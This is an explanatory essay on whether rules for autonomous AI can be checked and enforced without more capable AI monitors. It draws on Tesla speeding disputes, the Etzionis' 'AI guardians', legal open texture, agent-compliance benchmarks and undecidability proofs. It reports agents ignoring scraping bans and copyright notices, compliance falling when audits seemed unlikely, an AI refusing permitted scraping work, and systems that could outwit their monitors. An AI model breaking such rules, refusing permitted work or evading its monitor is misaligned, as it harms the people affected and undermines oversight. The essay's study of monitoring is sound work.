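# Can rules for autonomous AI systems be enforced worldwide without a more capable AI to check compliance?

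## The question and the argument for AI monitors

Rules for autonomous AI systems are legal or moral requirements, such as "obey the law" or "do no harm", that people want machines to follow when choosing their own actions. Such proposals go back at least to the robot laws in Isaac Asimov's fiction. A rule has little force unless somebody can check whether a machine has followed it, and some argue that people cannot do this for complex programs that keep learning. On that view, other AI systems must do the checking, and they may need to be more capable than the systems they check. If so, a government or treaty body without such a checker could not enforce its rules for AI.

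### A car that learns to speed

In *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* (2016), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni give the example of a self-driving car that keeps collecting data after its release. The car detects that many human drivers break the speed limit and starts speeding too, although no programmer told it to.

If a self-driving car speeds, a passenger who is awake might notice, a speed camera would record the speed, and the maker could find it in the data that the car sends back. But the speed alone would not show why the car was speeding. The programmers may have allowed it, the owner may have asked for it, or the car may have learned it while driving.

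By 2026 a fairly similar car was on European roads. Tesla sells a system that steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches. Tesla called it Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, until October 2026, and now calls it Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. The Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, approved it in April. *Sweden may oppose Tesla’s supervised self-driving tech in Europe over speeding concerns* (2026), a Reuters story on TimesLIVE, describes two functions that affect speed. "Speed offset" lets the driver set a margin above the legal limit. "Contextual max speed" adjusts the car's top speed to the flow of traffic.

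In *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) called on the EU to reject both. Auto.cz's *Tesla FSD znovu naráží na rychlostní limity* reported that ETSC objects to only one part of the contextual function, the use of other cars' speed to work out the limit, because those cars may be speeding. ETSC accepts that road layout and markings can help a car to work out the limit.

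That is almost what the Etzionis worry about, except that Tesla's engineers put the function there on purpose. The Etzionis' own evidence also involves deliberate design. *Keeping AI Legal* (Etzioni and Etzioni, 2016) repeats the claim that cars may learn to speed from other drivers, but it cites a BBC story headlined "Google's Driverless Cars Designed to Exceed Speed Limit". A car designed to speed poses an easier problem than one that taught itself, because an investigator can ask its makers about their decision.

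People have caught Tesla's cars speeding by simple means. Johanna.be, a Belgian group that campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists, drove one for about 400 km over three days in July. The car exceeded the limit on most of the 30 km/h stretches tested around Brussels and averaged 44 km/h, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla’s supervised self-driving system often misreads speed limits, Belgian safety group finds* (2026). The screen often displayed a limit of 50 even when it also showed that the car had recognised the 30 signs. According to Auto.cz, the testers used neither of the disputed speed functions, so the result is evidence that the car misapplies limits but doesn't show whether it copies other drivers.

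The evidence in the United States was thinner still. The federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, confirmed on 9 October that it was reviewing claims about driverless Tesla taxis in school zones. AutoSpies' *NHTSA Opens Probe For Tesla Robotaxis Speeding And Ignoring School Zones* says the review was prompted by a petition with three video links, three social media reports and one report to the agency's defects office. These are only allegations so far, but they show that bystanders can at least report suspected violations.

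Tesla has far more data than any of these outsiders, but the fleet-wide safety studies in its *Article 39* dashboard do not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the driving scene. The company has also published a study which found that its cars match the speed of surrounding traffic. This is a weak reply to a charge of speeding, since the surrounding traffic may be speeding too.

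### What the terms mean

An *autonomous system* is a machine or program that chooses its own actions over some period without a person approving each one. The supervised Tesla qualifies because its driver, who watches the road and can step in, does not approve each turn of the wheel. A *general rule* is a legal or moral requirement that covers many situations without listing the exact actions it forbids. "Obey traffic law" is general, and "do no harm" is much more so. A 30 km/h limit on a particular street is very specific, which makes speeding an unusually easy case.

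*Verification* means establishing whether a party or system has complied with a rule. *Enforcement* is verification plus the means to prevent, stop or penalise a breach. Johanna.be did some verification but had no power to enforce the rules, so it sent its report to the RDW and the Flemish transport ministry and asked them to reassess their approvals. A *monitor* is a person, program or AI system that checks another system's behaviour against a rule. Examples include speed cameras and the Belgian testers.

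Building a rule into a machine differs from enforcing the rule on the machine or on its owner. Tesla's speed margin shows how. In November the RDW approved a cut in the largest offset from 50% to 10%, as Afonso (2026), in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, reported. In a 30 km/h zone the highest speed that a driver can select falls from 45 to 33 km/h, and the margin returns to zero each time the car starts, according to the Romanian article *Tesla schimbă regulile pentru șoferii din Europa. Ce restricții apar*. No police officer has to catch a driver who selects 45, because the car no longer offers 45. (Whether 33 is lawful is another matter. The UN regulation that ETSC invokes bars default offsets above the limit, and the reset may or may not satisfy it.)

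Penalties, by contrast, fall on people. TechRadar's *'I wasn't driving'* reports that a Tesla driver caught speeding by Colorado police blamed the software, but owners are still getting speeding tickets. Denmark's road authority likewise holds that drivers are fully responsible for keeping to the limit while the system is on. Sweden's Transport Administration instead said in an April 2026 letter that it wanted the car made unable to speed. The same disagreement has come up in a UN working party on vehicle rules, where ETSC's representative argued for assistance systems that technically enforce the limits they detect, according to minutes on GlobalAutoRegs.

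Both approaches still require verification. Someone has to confirm that the built-in limit exists and survives the next software update. TechCentral.ie's *Tesla’s Christmas wish* explains that in Europe an authority tests every update before release and can refuse it, while in the United States nobody approves driver-assistance software in advance. Holding the driver responsible works only if there is a driver. The Etzionis recall a California policeman who stopped a Google self-driving car for going too slowly, and they ask whom he could have cited: the passenger, the owner, the programmer or the computer.

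One more phrase needs care. *More capable*, as used here, means better than the system checked at the tasks which that system performs. People often run this together with three other advantages that a monitor might have:

- It may be *faster*. A program can compare speed with the limit many times a second and could cut in before a crash, yet be unable to steer.
- It may be *better informed*. A monitor with an up-to-date map of speed limits can catch a car that has the wrong limit on its screen, however well the car drives.
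- It may be *harder to deceive*. A roadside radar measures speed for itself and does not depend on what the car reports.

A cheap device can have all three and still be unable to drive. So even if a monitor must be fast, or must have its own sources of information, it does not follow that it must be more capable.

### AI guardians

The Etzionis call an AI system that oversees another AI system an *AI guardian*. They divide AI programs into operational programs, which do the work, and oversight programs, which check that the operational ones stay within the law and their programmers' guidelines. They give three reasons why AI has to supply at least part of this oversight.

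Operational systems keep learning after release and may stray far from their original guidelines. The Etzionis say no human can follow these changes and judge whether they are lawful, especially as they happen. They conclude in *Keeping AI Legal* that a regulator cannot test a car once, certify it and assume it will stay the same. The European practice of testing every update partly addresses this problem because it catches changes the maker ships, but it would miss changes a car made to itself between updates. The strength of the argument from learning for a given product therefore depends on whether the learning takes place in the maker's data centre or in the car. A spokesperson for the Flemish transport ministry has called Tesla's product "a learning system", a description that doesn't specify where the learning happens.

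The systems are also opaque. The Etzionis cite three reasons from Jenna Burrell of the University of California, Berkeley: owners may keep an algorithm secret, the public may lack the training to understand it, or machine learning and the large number of programmers may make it opaque even to the people who built it. A court can overcome the first two by ordering a company to open its files and hiring an expert to read them, but the expert won't understand an algorithm that is opaque to its own builders.

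In Etzioni and Etzioni's main legal example, a bank tells its software supplier that the program must not use race, or any proxy for it such as zip code, to decide on loans. Rejected Black applicants then show a court that the program accepted white applicants with equal or worse credit scores. The court can establish discrimination from these records, but it also wants to know whether the bank secretly ordered it or the program found by itself that race was a useful proxy, because the law punishes deliberate offences more harshly. The Etzionis say an expert witness would have to answer that no person can determine this from the program, which keeps no record of the steps it took.

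Their remaining reason is autonomy, meaning that the machines make many choices without asking anyone. Their example is automatic emergency braking, which stops a car when it senses danger and which drivers complain gives false alarms. This reason is weaker than the other two, because engineers can test an emergency brake on a track even though it acts by itself. But autonomy does remove the person who could have caught a mistake in time.

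Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, raised a worry that the Etzionis, writing in the same year, mostly leave aside. His list of AI's problematic characteristics includes autonomy and loss of control, and also that people can develop AI discreetly and in many places. A guardian AI can monitor only the systems that the authorities know about.

The guardians themselves come in five kinds in *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*:

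- An *interrogator* finds out why something happened. A company that has bought several hundred drones and seen a series of them crash would use one to tell sabotage from a design flaw or a fault in the AI.
- An *auditor* reviews decisions that software has shaped, such as the choice of treatment for intensive-care patients in a hospital.
- A *monitor*, in the Etzionis' narrower sense of the word, travels with a learning machine and checks that its learning does not lead it to break the law. This is their remedy for the speeding car.
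- An *enforcer* acts on a breach. If hackers repeatedly break into a military contractor's computers, it warns the contractor, and if the contractor does nothing it alerts the clients or suspends the contractor's clearance.
- An *ethics bot* works out its owner's moral preferences from his or her past behaviour and steers the owner's machines accordingly, for example towards saving fuel when the law would permit a higher speed.

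The ethics bot differs from the others because it serves the owner's values in matters that the law leaves to choice. The others extend what Etzioni and Etzioni call preventive law, such as routine audits, speed cameras and customs officers. Etzioni and Etzioni say that guardians need a tiny fraction of the time and money that human inspectors do, and are less likely to violate privacy or steal trade secrets because they have no motives or interests of their own. The case for trusting a guardian depends heavily on this claim about motives, which is an assumption.

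The Etzionis explicitly deny that a guardian must be smarter than the system it watches. They say it only has to be capable enough that the other system does not outwit or short-circuit it. They compare it to a household circuit breaker, which is far less sophisticated than the wiring and appliances it protects, but is reliable, and which a person can trip in an emergency. The breaker needs no information about the appliances because it responds only to the current, cutting the supply when the current gets too high.

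The comparison with a circuit breaker fits a speed limit well but a bank loan badly, because no single reading corresponds to discrimination. Household wiring also never tries to get round the breaker, whereas the Etzionis require that the guardian not be outwitted, which becomes harder as the system it monitors becomes more cunning. They seem to have recognized this. In *Keeping AI Legal* they write that guardians will have to become smarter as operational programs improve, and that people may have little choice but to use AI to check AI. The two articles do not strictly contradict each other, since a guardian can improve in step with the system it monitors and still be simpler, but *Keeping AI Legal* is considerably closer to the view that only an equally capable system can police an AI.

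The Etzionis give a two-part answer to the question of who will guard the guardians. First, people will put them in place. Programmers will install some at the request of owners and users, and courts and police will use others. Second, people will keep the final say, since every system, guardians included, should have an off switch. In the law journal, the Etzionis more modestly admit that they have "no new answer" to the question, only the hope of a switch that is easy to find. But a person with a switch still needs to know when to use it, and the Etzionis' case for guardians began from the claim that people lack that knowledge.

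### The stronger argument

The Etzionis wanted guardians on the research agenda. A stronger argument takes over their reasons and concludes that without highly capable AI monitors nobody can enforce general rules on AI at all. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. General rules for autonomous systems need enforcement.
2. Enforcement needs knowledge of whether the systems comply.
3. People and ordinary software cannot supply that knowledge for complex, learning systems.
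4. So AI systems must supply it.
5. An AI system that does this must be at least as capable as the system it checks.
6. The checking system needs checking in turn.
7. All of this must hold in every country.

The consequences for regulators depend on which premise fails. If people with ordinary tools can check compliance with a particular rule, the argument fails for that rule at premise 3. If it fails only at premise 5, regulators still need AI monitors, but they could use small, old and well-understood ones.

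Almost everyone grants that rules need some enforcement, but how much is less clear. Etzioni and Etzioni remark that free societies do not want every law fully enforced, since most citizens break one at some point, and a standard of perfect compliance would make any monitor look inadequate. Enforcement also depends less on knowledge (premise 2) than it appears to. A police officer with a radar gun needs to know the car's speed but nothing about its reasoning. The court in the loan case needs to know more, but only because the law there depends on intent.

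The argument depends mostly on premise 3, the claim that people and ordinary software cannot check compliance, which is disputed. A small campaign group found the Tesla's speeding in three days, which is evidence against the premise. The bank's loan program is evidence for it, because people can see the outcome but not its cause. Compliance with a general rule such as "do no harm" is even harder to check.

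Step 4 does not follow from premise 3 as stated. AI systems may be unable to supply the knowledge either, in which case nobody can. *Keeping AI Legal* takes a middle position in its abstract, which is that *unassisted* inspectors and police cannot keep AI within the law, so they need AI programs to help them. This would give inspectors AI tools rather than replace them with AI.

Premise 5, on capability, is the most contested, and the Etzionis are among those who reject it. Its plausibility depends largely on whether its defenders mean skill at the task or one of the other advantages, such as speed or independent information. Few dispute premise 6, that the checker needs checking, but people disagree about whether the chain of checkers can end with a person, a switch or something simpler than an AI.

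The Etzionis' work gives the least attention to premise 7, the demand that the arrangement hold in every country. They raise global enforcement once, to cast doubt on a ban on smart machines, and do not ask whether a duty to use guardians would face the same difficulty. The regulation of road vehicles suggests that it would. According to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), approval of Tesla's system across the EU takes at least 15 of the 27 member states, with 65% of the population between them, and a vote may come on 15 December 2026. Until then, some member states allow the system and others do not, while the United States requires no approval. These differences are tolerable for cars, because a car that speeds in Colorado endangers nobody in Ghent. But an autonomous weapon, or a program that anyone can copy and run from another country, can cause harm across borders, so one state without enforcement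 may be enough to undo the efforts of the rest.

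## Stating legal and moral rules so that compliance can be checked

Any monitor has to compare behaviour with a standard. A speed camera uses a numerical limit that a road authority chose in advance. The rule "drive with due care" sets no such limit, so whoever enforces it must decide what due care required on that road in that weather before they can say whether the driver took it. The difficulty of checking compliance therefore depends on the wording of the rule as well as the complexity of the machine.

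### Rules, standards and open texture

Lawyers call "under 50 km/h" a rule and "drive with due care" a standard. A rule in this narrow sense, or *precise rule*, fixes in advance what counts as a breach, while a standard leaves part of that decision to the person who applies it afterwards. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that precise rules take more work to write and standards take more work to apply, so precision is worth the effort for conduct that happens often. Machines that make the same choice millions of times are therefore good candidates for precise rules. But precise rules are also cruder, since a 50 km/h limit forbids driving at 55 on an empty road at dawn and permits driving at 49 past a school in fog.

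Even precise rules leave some cases undecided. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this *open texture*. General words have a core of cases they plainly cover and a "penumbra" of cases where their application is in doubt. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on training AI with formalised law, repeats his example of a ban on vehicles in a park. The ban plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, toy cars or a tank on a war memorial. Better sensors would not settle the question of the tank, because nobody disputes what the object is. The council that wrote the ban probably never thought about tanks, so there is no answer to discover and a judge has to decide.

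### Asimov's laws and the meaning of harm

Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics are very general. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the first two laws. Asimov based many of his plots on the ways these laws go wrong, and the rule "do no harm" has the same defects.

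In "Liar!", a mind-reading robot counts hurt feelings as harm, so it tells people what they want to hear, which hurts them more when they find out. In "Runaround", a robot with a strengthened drive to protect itself receives a casual order to fetch selenium from a dangerous pool. It circles the pool at the distance where its drives to obey and to protect itself balance. In "Little Lost Robot", the duty to prevent harm makes robots keep dragging workers away from brief, harmless doses of radiation. The makers remove this duty from some robots, and a psychologist points out that such a robot could drop a weight on a man, knowing it could catch the weight, and then choose not to. *The Naked Sun* describes how one robot can poison a drink and another can serve it without either knowing that a person will die.

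A monitor must also answer all of these questions. Remote consequences are probably the hardest, since the monitor must either predict them in time to intervene or trace them back afterwards through the acts of other people and machines.

In 1994, Oren Etzioni, who later proposed AI guardians, and Daniel Weld tried to make the first law more exact. In *The First Law of Robotics*, they left it to people to list the conditions that a planning program must respect. A "dont-disturb" condition rules out any plan that would make a given statement false. For instance, it could bar an agent told to free disk space from deleting any file that has no backup. A "restore" condition lets the agent change something temporarily but gives it the added goal of changing it back. A checker can mechanically compare a plan's predicted effects with the list. But the list covers only the harms that somebody thought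 of, and the comparison is only as good as the program's predictions. Weld and Etzioni also forecast that society would reject autonomous agents without credible means of making them safe. Noam Kolt's *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) observes that society has not rejected them.

Later attempts had the same limit. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent with a ranked list of principles such as "do no harm" and "do not damage property". The agent picks the action that violates the list least, but it relies on something outside itself for the hard part, which is determining which actions violate which principle. The paper concludes that programmers can implement a general guideline only in a reduced form, preferably with one clear interpretation.

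Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) show in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* that a rule reduced to a programmable form can work well but is fragile. They put two humanoid robots in an arena with a right button and a wrong one. One robot played a human who did not know which button was right. The other had this information, predicted where the "human" was heading, scored five possible actions by their outcomes, and waved its arms if the "human" approached the wrong button. Harm was defined exactly, as pressing the wrong button. The experimenters then changed the one line of code that scored the outcomes. One change made the robot take the reward for itself, and another made it direct the "human" to the wrong button. So even when a rule is exact enough to program, someone still has to check that the program contains it.

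### A traffic standard that becomes a formula

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to keep a "sufficient distance" from the vehicle ahead to avoid a collision if it suddenly slows or stops. "Sufficient" is a standard, but the stated purpose makes it possible to calculate a distance. Suppose that the car in front brakes hard. The car behind carries on at full speed during its driver's reaction time and then brakes as well. The gap must at least equal the difference between the two stopping distances:

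$$d = v_r t + \frac{v_r^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $t$ is the reaction time, and $b_r$ and $b_f$ are the rates at which the cars brake. (The formula assumes that the rear car brakes no harder than the front one.)

Suppose two cars are travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, and the rear driver takes one second to react when the front car brakes. The rear car brakes at 6 m/s² and the front car at 8 m/s². The rear car travels 13.9 m before braking and 16.1 m while braking, a total of 30 m. The front car stops in 12.1 m, so the gap must be about 18 m to avoid a collision. At 100 km/h it must be 44 m. If a computer reacts in half a second, 11 m is enough at 50 km/h. With a one-second reaction time and bad tyres that limit the rear car's braking to 4 m/s², the gap at that speed must be 26 m.

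Engineers at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, published a more cautious formula of this kind in 2017. It accounts for the possibility that the rear car speeds up during the reaction time.

Choosing the 6 and the 8 takes judgement about how much risk is acceptable. If the front car might brake at 10 m/s², the required gap grows to 20 m. But an authority can make this choice once and in public, and afterwards a monitor needs only a radar and some arithmetic. The rule also needs exceptions. When another car cuts into the gap, the driver behind has done nothing wrong and needs time to fall back. The list of exceptions is never quite complete, as Hart would have expected, but the formula settles most motorway cases.

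### Weighing civilian deaths against military advantage

The law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive" in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions sets out this rule, known as proportionality. One could try to write it as a formula under which an attack is lawful only if the expected harm is no greater than $k$ times the expected advantage.

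Suppose a commander wants to destroy a bridge that carries ammunition, and expects ten civilians to die. Software can help to estimate the number of deaths from the size of the bomb and the number of people nearby. Destroying the bridge may delay the enemy's shells by two days. No common unit exists for comparing that delay with ten deaths, and the law doesn't specify how many deaths a given military advantage can justify. Experts don't agree on this either. The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the war crimes prosecutor thought it unlikely that a human rights lawyer and an experienced commander would give the same relative weight to military advantage and civilian harm. The Yugoslavia tribunal later asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected, but applying that test also requires a judgment about what is reasonable.

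The rule on following distance was easier to state precisely because it has a single aim, avoiding a collision, and the distance needed can be calculated from physics. Proportionality, however, requires weighing one good against another. States could agree on a number for $k$, but that would replace the present rule with a much cruder one.

Part of the commander's duty may still be checkable. *Closing the Loop* suggests that open-ended legal reasoning could have formal quality requirements, for example that a balancing test must discuss every right affected. By analogy, a clerk could check that the commander recorded an estimate of civilian deaths before the attack, although a commander could meet every such requirement and still decide badly. This kind of check needs a record of the steps. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026), which introduces a test of rule-following in groups of AI agents, notes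 that an agent's final answer does not show whether it verified its authorisation or applied the required safeguards.

### Designing AI to refuse illegal acts

If many laws are hard to translate into code, developers might instead build machines that read the law as people do. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose this for AI agents, which they define as systems that do computer-based tasks as competently as human experts. A *law-following AI* is loyal to its user but refuses to act illegally on the user's behalf. The paper contrasts it with an "AI henchman", which breaks the law for its user whenever it expects to get away with it.

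Older proposals mostly assumed that programmers would hard-code a small set of legal constraints. O'Keefe and colleagues cite Ashley Deeks, a law professor, who wrote that the makers of autonomous weapons would have to encode every applicable rule of the law of armed conflict. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that this assumption is outdated because language models can already read a statute with some reliability and look up case law, and could in future consult a lawyer in hard cases.

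Proponents of law-following AI give priority to central parts of criminal, constitutional and basic tort law rather than demanding perfect obedience to every law, and they would perhaps let an AI agent run some legal risk. They think the case is strongest for AI agents that exercise government power. According to *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), an independent critique, the proposal rests on the ordinary law of agency, under which an employee or other agent must obey the law whatever the principal wants.

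Some laws written for people do not fit AI systems. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that acts that are harmless when people do them may be harmful at the speed and scale of AI, and that concepts such as intent are hard to apply to software. An AI agent could obey such laws to the letter and still do damage.

AI laboratories also write their own rules, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, and train their models on them. These documents mix precise prohibitions with standards such as "be warm". Developers often use other models to judge compliance at scale, so it matters whether those judges agree.

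AI judges often disagree about whether a written rule has been followed. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had five judge models apply 56 rules from an AI constitution to test scenarios. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the scenarios. Giving the judges guidance on interpretation reduced the disagreement. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) had each judge apply a Model Spec rule alone and then as part of the full set of 57. Judgments changed by a statistically significant amount for between 64.9% and 78.9% of the rules, depending on the model, and generally became more lenient with the full set. Many of the large shifts concerned style, but the judges also became more lenient about top-level rules, including the one on preventing imminent real-world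 harm. A laboratory could therefore change its model's compliance score by switching judges or by changing whether the judge sees each rule alone or with the others.

### Tests of whether agents obey

Three studies from 2026 tested agents against rules that are much easier to apply. In *ScrapeBench*, Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026) told six agents to scrape (automatically copy) the landing pages of 1,626 popular websites that prohibit scraping. Given a plain request, five agents almost never complied with the prohibition, and Grok complied 11% of the time. When the prompt linked to the sites' rules, the agents usually opened them but mostly scraped anyway. GPT-5.2, for example, fetched the file of crawler instructions every time but complied in only 14% of cases. Pasting the full text of the rules into the prompt raised compliance above 70% for GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini.

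High compliance did not always mean that an agent had applied the rule. When users told Claude to ignore the terms, it refused 99.7% of the time on sites that prohibit scraping and 98.5% of the time on sites that do not. Human participants also did poorly at telling the two kinds of site apart. Among those given the plain request, participants shown prohibited sites refused 49% of the time and those shown permitted sites 39%.

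Images gave similar results. *Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) had 11 models choose pictures for websites, merchandise and investor presentations from a pool of 100 public-domain photographs and 100 similar copyrighted ones. Each file carried a copyright notice that the models could read. The models picked copyrighted images in 38% to 50% of runs, when random choice would give about 50%. An instruction to respect copyright cut this to between 10% and 25%. Human participants picked copyrighted images 36% of the time without the instruction and almost never with it. In about 45 of 100 violations examined, the model never opened the notice.

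*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested 12 models as a company's purchasing assistant. A regulation required environmentally certified suppliers, but the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and an uncertified one charged $2,800. When the rule was firmly worded, ten models complied in every trial, and the other two complied in 96% and 83% of trials. When the models were also told that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell in seven of them, including Gemini 3 Flash, where it dropped from 100% to 34%. A well-known study of daycare centres found a similar effect in parents, who came late more often after a fine was introduced because they treated it as a price.

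All of these models are older than the flagship models of autumn 2026, so the rates may be out of date. It matters more for monitoring that the agents broke rules whose violations were easy to detect. A log of web addresses shows whether an agent fetched a page, a line of metadata shows who owns a photograph, and a list of certified suppliers shows whether a seller is certified. Poor compliance is a reason to have monitors, but it does not show that the monitors must be highly capable.

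### Enforcing the law on the users instead

One objection to law-following AI is that it is unnecessary. If engineers can make an AI that recognises illegal acts, the police can use the same ability to catch people who break the law with AI. Owners who fear punishment will then make their agents obey the law, much as employers do with staff. Another objection is that building obedience into one agent achieves little if a customer who dislikes it can buy an agent without it.

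O'Keefe and colleagues present law-following AI as a complement to holding owners liable. But they expect an AI henchman to avoid mainly the offences that are easy to detect and trace, and an owner who profits from the rest has little reason to look closely. Liability is also weak where legal immunity protects officials, and penalties come only after damage that an AI could have prevented by refusing to break the law.

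The reply is persuasive for government and irreversible harm, but less so for everyday commerce, where fines and lawsuits work tolerably well. Under either approach, someone has to work out whether a given act was illegal, and the word "excessive" is no easier to apply when the duty falls on the owner instead of the agent.

### Which rules need judgement

Checking compliance with rules on speed limits, following distances, supplier certificates and image licences requires no judgement in individual cases. People use judgement when they set the limit or list what is allowed, and a simple program can then check each case.

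Website terms are an intermediate case because someone must read and understand each document, but only once. Imperial and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify the terms of 1,895 sites, checked 15% of the results by hand, and found about 98% agreement. A program that read only the crawler instructions, which follow a fixed format, would have missed the prohibition on 1,024 of the 1,626 prohibited sites. An intelligent reader is therefore useful for preparing the check, which then only requires comparing addresses.

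Due care, reasonableness and proportionality require judgement each time, except in plain cases such as a car driving into a parked bus in daylight. AI may apply settled law more consistently than people do. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that had earlier been tested on 31 US federal judges. The model followed precedent and ignored how sympathetic the defendant was, whereas sympathy had slightly swayed the judges. But in unclear cases there may be no settled answer to apply. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) warns that a model asked whether an ambulance is a "vehicle" may present one reading as fact and hide the others. Posner would leave close calls to people. In a lecture reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he preferred a human's coin toss to a model's, because people could then dispute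 the result. A more capable monitor could find more precedents, but that would not give it the authority to choose between readings.

Applying the rule "do no harm" requires judging what counts as harm and predicting what an action will cause. If an agent foresees consequences that its monitor cannot, it can do harm that the monitor will approve as safe. The case for a highly capable monitor is strongest for rules of this kind. Legislators can reduce the number of such rules by rewriting them so that evidence can confirm compliance, but a narrower rule will always permit some harm that the original was meant to forbid.

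## What can be proved about whether a program will obey

Even if a rule is so exact that nobody disputes what counts as a breach, somebody must still find out whether a given program will ever break it. They could read the code before the program runs, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can predict even whether a program will ever finish. Later authors extended his result to robots and AI systems, and some conclude that no general method can verify that a robot will act ethically or legally. These results are the most rigorous evidence for premise 3 of the argument for AI monitors, the claim that people and ordinary software cannot check compliance.

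### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

A program *halts* if it finishes after some number of steps. A program with a loop may run forever. The *halting problem* is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will halt on that input. Running a program can show that it halts but not that it never will, because a program still running after an hour may stop in the next minute or never.

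A cleverer method might read the code instead. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, give a short proof that no such method works for every program. Suppose that somebody has written a perfect predictor, which takes any program and any input and always answers correctly whether the program will halt. A program is itself a piece of text, so another program can take it as input. With the predictor as a component, one can write a program, here called Contrary, that works as follows:

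1. Contrary takes the text of some program as its input.
2. It runs the predictor to find out whether that program halts when it receives its own text as input.
3. If the answer is "yes", Contrary enters an endless loop. If the answer is "no", Contrary stops.

When Contrary is given its own text, it loops forever if the prediction is that it will halt, and halts if the prediction is that it won't. The predictor is wrong either way, so a perfect predictor cannot exist. Whether a program will halt is therefore *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question correctly in every case, however powerful the computer.

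Imperfect predictors exist. For instance, a simple tool can recognise programs without loops, which always halt. But every predictor must give a wrong answer, or no answer, for some programs.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost every question about what programs do. Take the rule "never send customer data abroad". A program that runs forever without doing anything obeys this rule, and some other program, here called Leaky, breaks it. For any program M and any input, one can then build a combined program that first runs M silently on that input and, if M finishes, behaves like Leaky. If M never halts, the combined program never sends anything and so complies. If M halts, the combined program leaks. A perfect test for leaks would therefore also be a perfect test for halting, which cannot exist. The same construction works for any rule about behaviour that some programs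 obey and others break. (Where the program that does nothing is the one in breach, as with "answer every customer", Leaky's place goes to a program that complies.)

Rice's theorem applies to a program's behaviour, not its text. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, notes that a checker can easily decide whether a program's description has at most 100 states. A checker can also decide whether the code contains any command that sends data, and a program without one cannot leak data.

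### A robot at a railway switch

Alfonseca and co-authors applied this construction to harm in 2021. Their harmful program runs some other computation and does the harmful act only if that computation finishes, so anyone who could always predict harm could also solve the halting problem. The proof would hold even if "harm" were defined precisely, as a single act that everyone could recognise. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) reports that Alfonseca and co-authors reached the same conclusion about whether people could contain an AI system.

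Englert and colleagues devised a case in which a computer cannot always find the right choice, even though one choice is clearly right and all the information is available. An engineer with a bad reputation delivers new control software for a railway switch and hands over the source code. A robot guard must hold her if the software could ever direct a train onto a track where people are working, and release her if it could not. No algorithm makes the right choice for every program she might deliver, so for some programs the robot will release a guilty engineer, hold an innocent one or never reach a decision. Englert and colleagues deliberately make no claim about whether a human guard would do better.

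They then have the engineer promise, truthfully, that her software always finishes within a time proportional to the length of its input. This doesn't help the robot, because her program could take a string of *n* signals, spend about *n* steps simulating some other computation, and misdirect the train only if that computation finishes within those steps. Every run finishes in the promised time, but signal strings can be any length, so to know whether any string would misdirect a train, the robot would have to know whether the other computation ever halts.

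Englert and colleagues admit that the example is artificial, and a real railway could instead refuse software that it cannot check. They also worry that a government whose autonomous weapon commits a war crime could excuse the crime as a mathematically unavoidable error. This would be a poor excuse, since the government could have chosen not to use a weapon whose program it could not check.

### Robots that consult their own monitor

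Unlike the programs in Turing's proof, robots run indefinitely and must respond quickly to their surroundings. *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour* (van Leeuwen and Wiedermann, 2021) therefore presents a model in which each robot repeatedly senses its situation, plans an action and carries it out. Each robot can also read the program and internal state of a robot it is about to influence.

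An observer watches two such robots and has access to both robots' programs, internal states and situations. The observer relies on a module that must say whether the message the first robot will send the second obeys a given rule. The module must answer "yes" or "no", never "I don't know". The rule only has to leave the first robot a real choice in at least one situation. For example, the second robot may be at a fork where going left is ethical and going right is not, and the first robot can tell it to go either way.

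The first result uses the halting problem. Imagine a robot that runs 100 steps of an unrelated computation in each cycle. It behaves well while the computation runs, but if the computation ever finishes, the robot switches to a mode that can break the rule. An observer can't use any algorithm to determine which robots of this kind will always behave. But the computation may need unlimited memory, which no real robot has.

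The main result covers robots with limited memory. A robot with access to the observer's module meets another robot of its own type at the fork and uses the module to predict what a robot of its type will do there. If the module predicts that the message will obey the rule, the robot sends "go right", which breaks it. If the module predicts that the message will break the rule, the robot sends "go left", which obeys it, so the module is wrong in both cases.

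This proof uses only the module's answer, not how the module arrived at it. It therefore also covers modules that are not algorithms, such as an unknown physical device or, in principle, a person, as long as the same question always gets the same answer.

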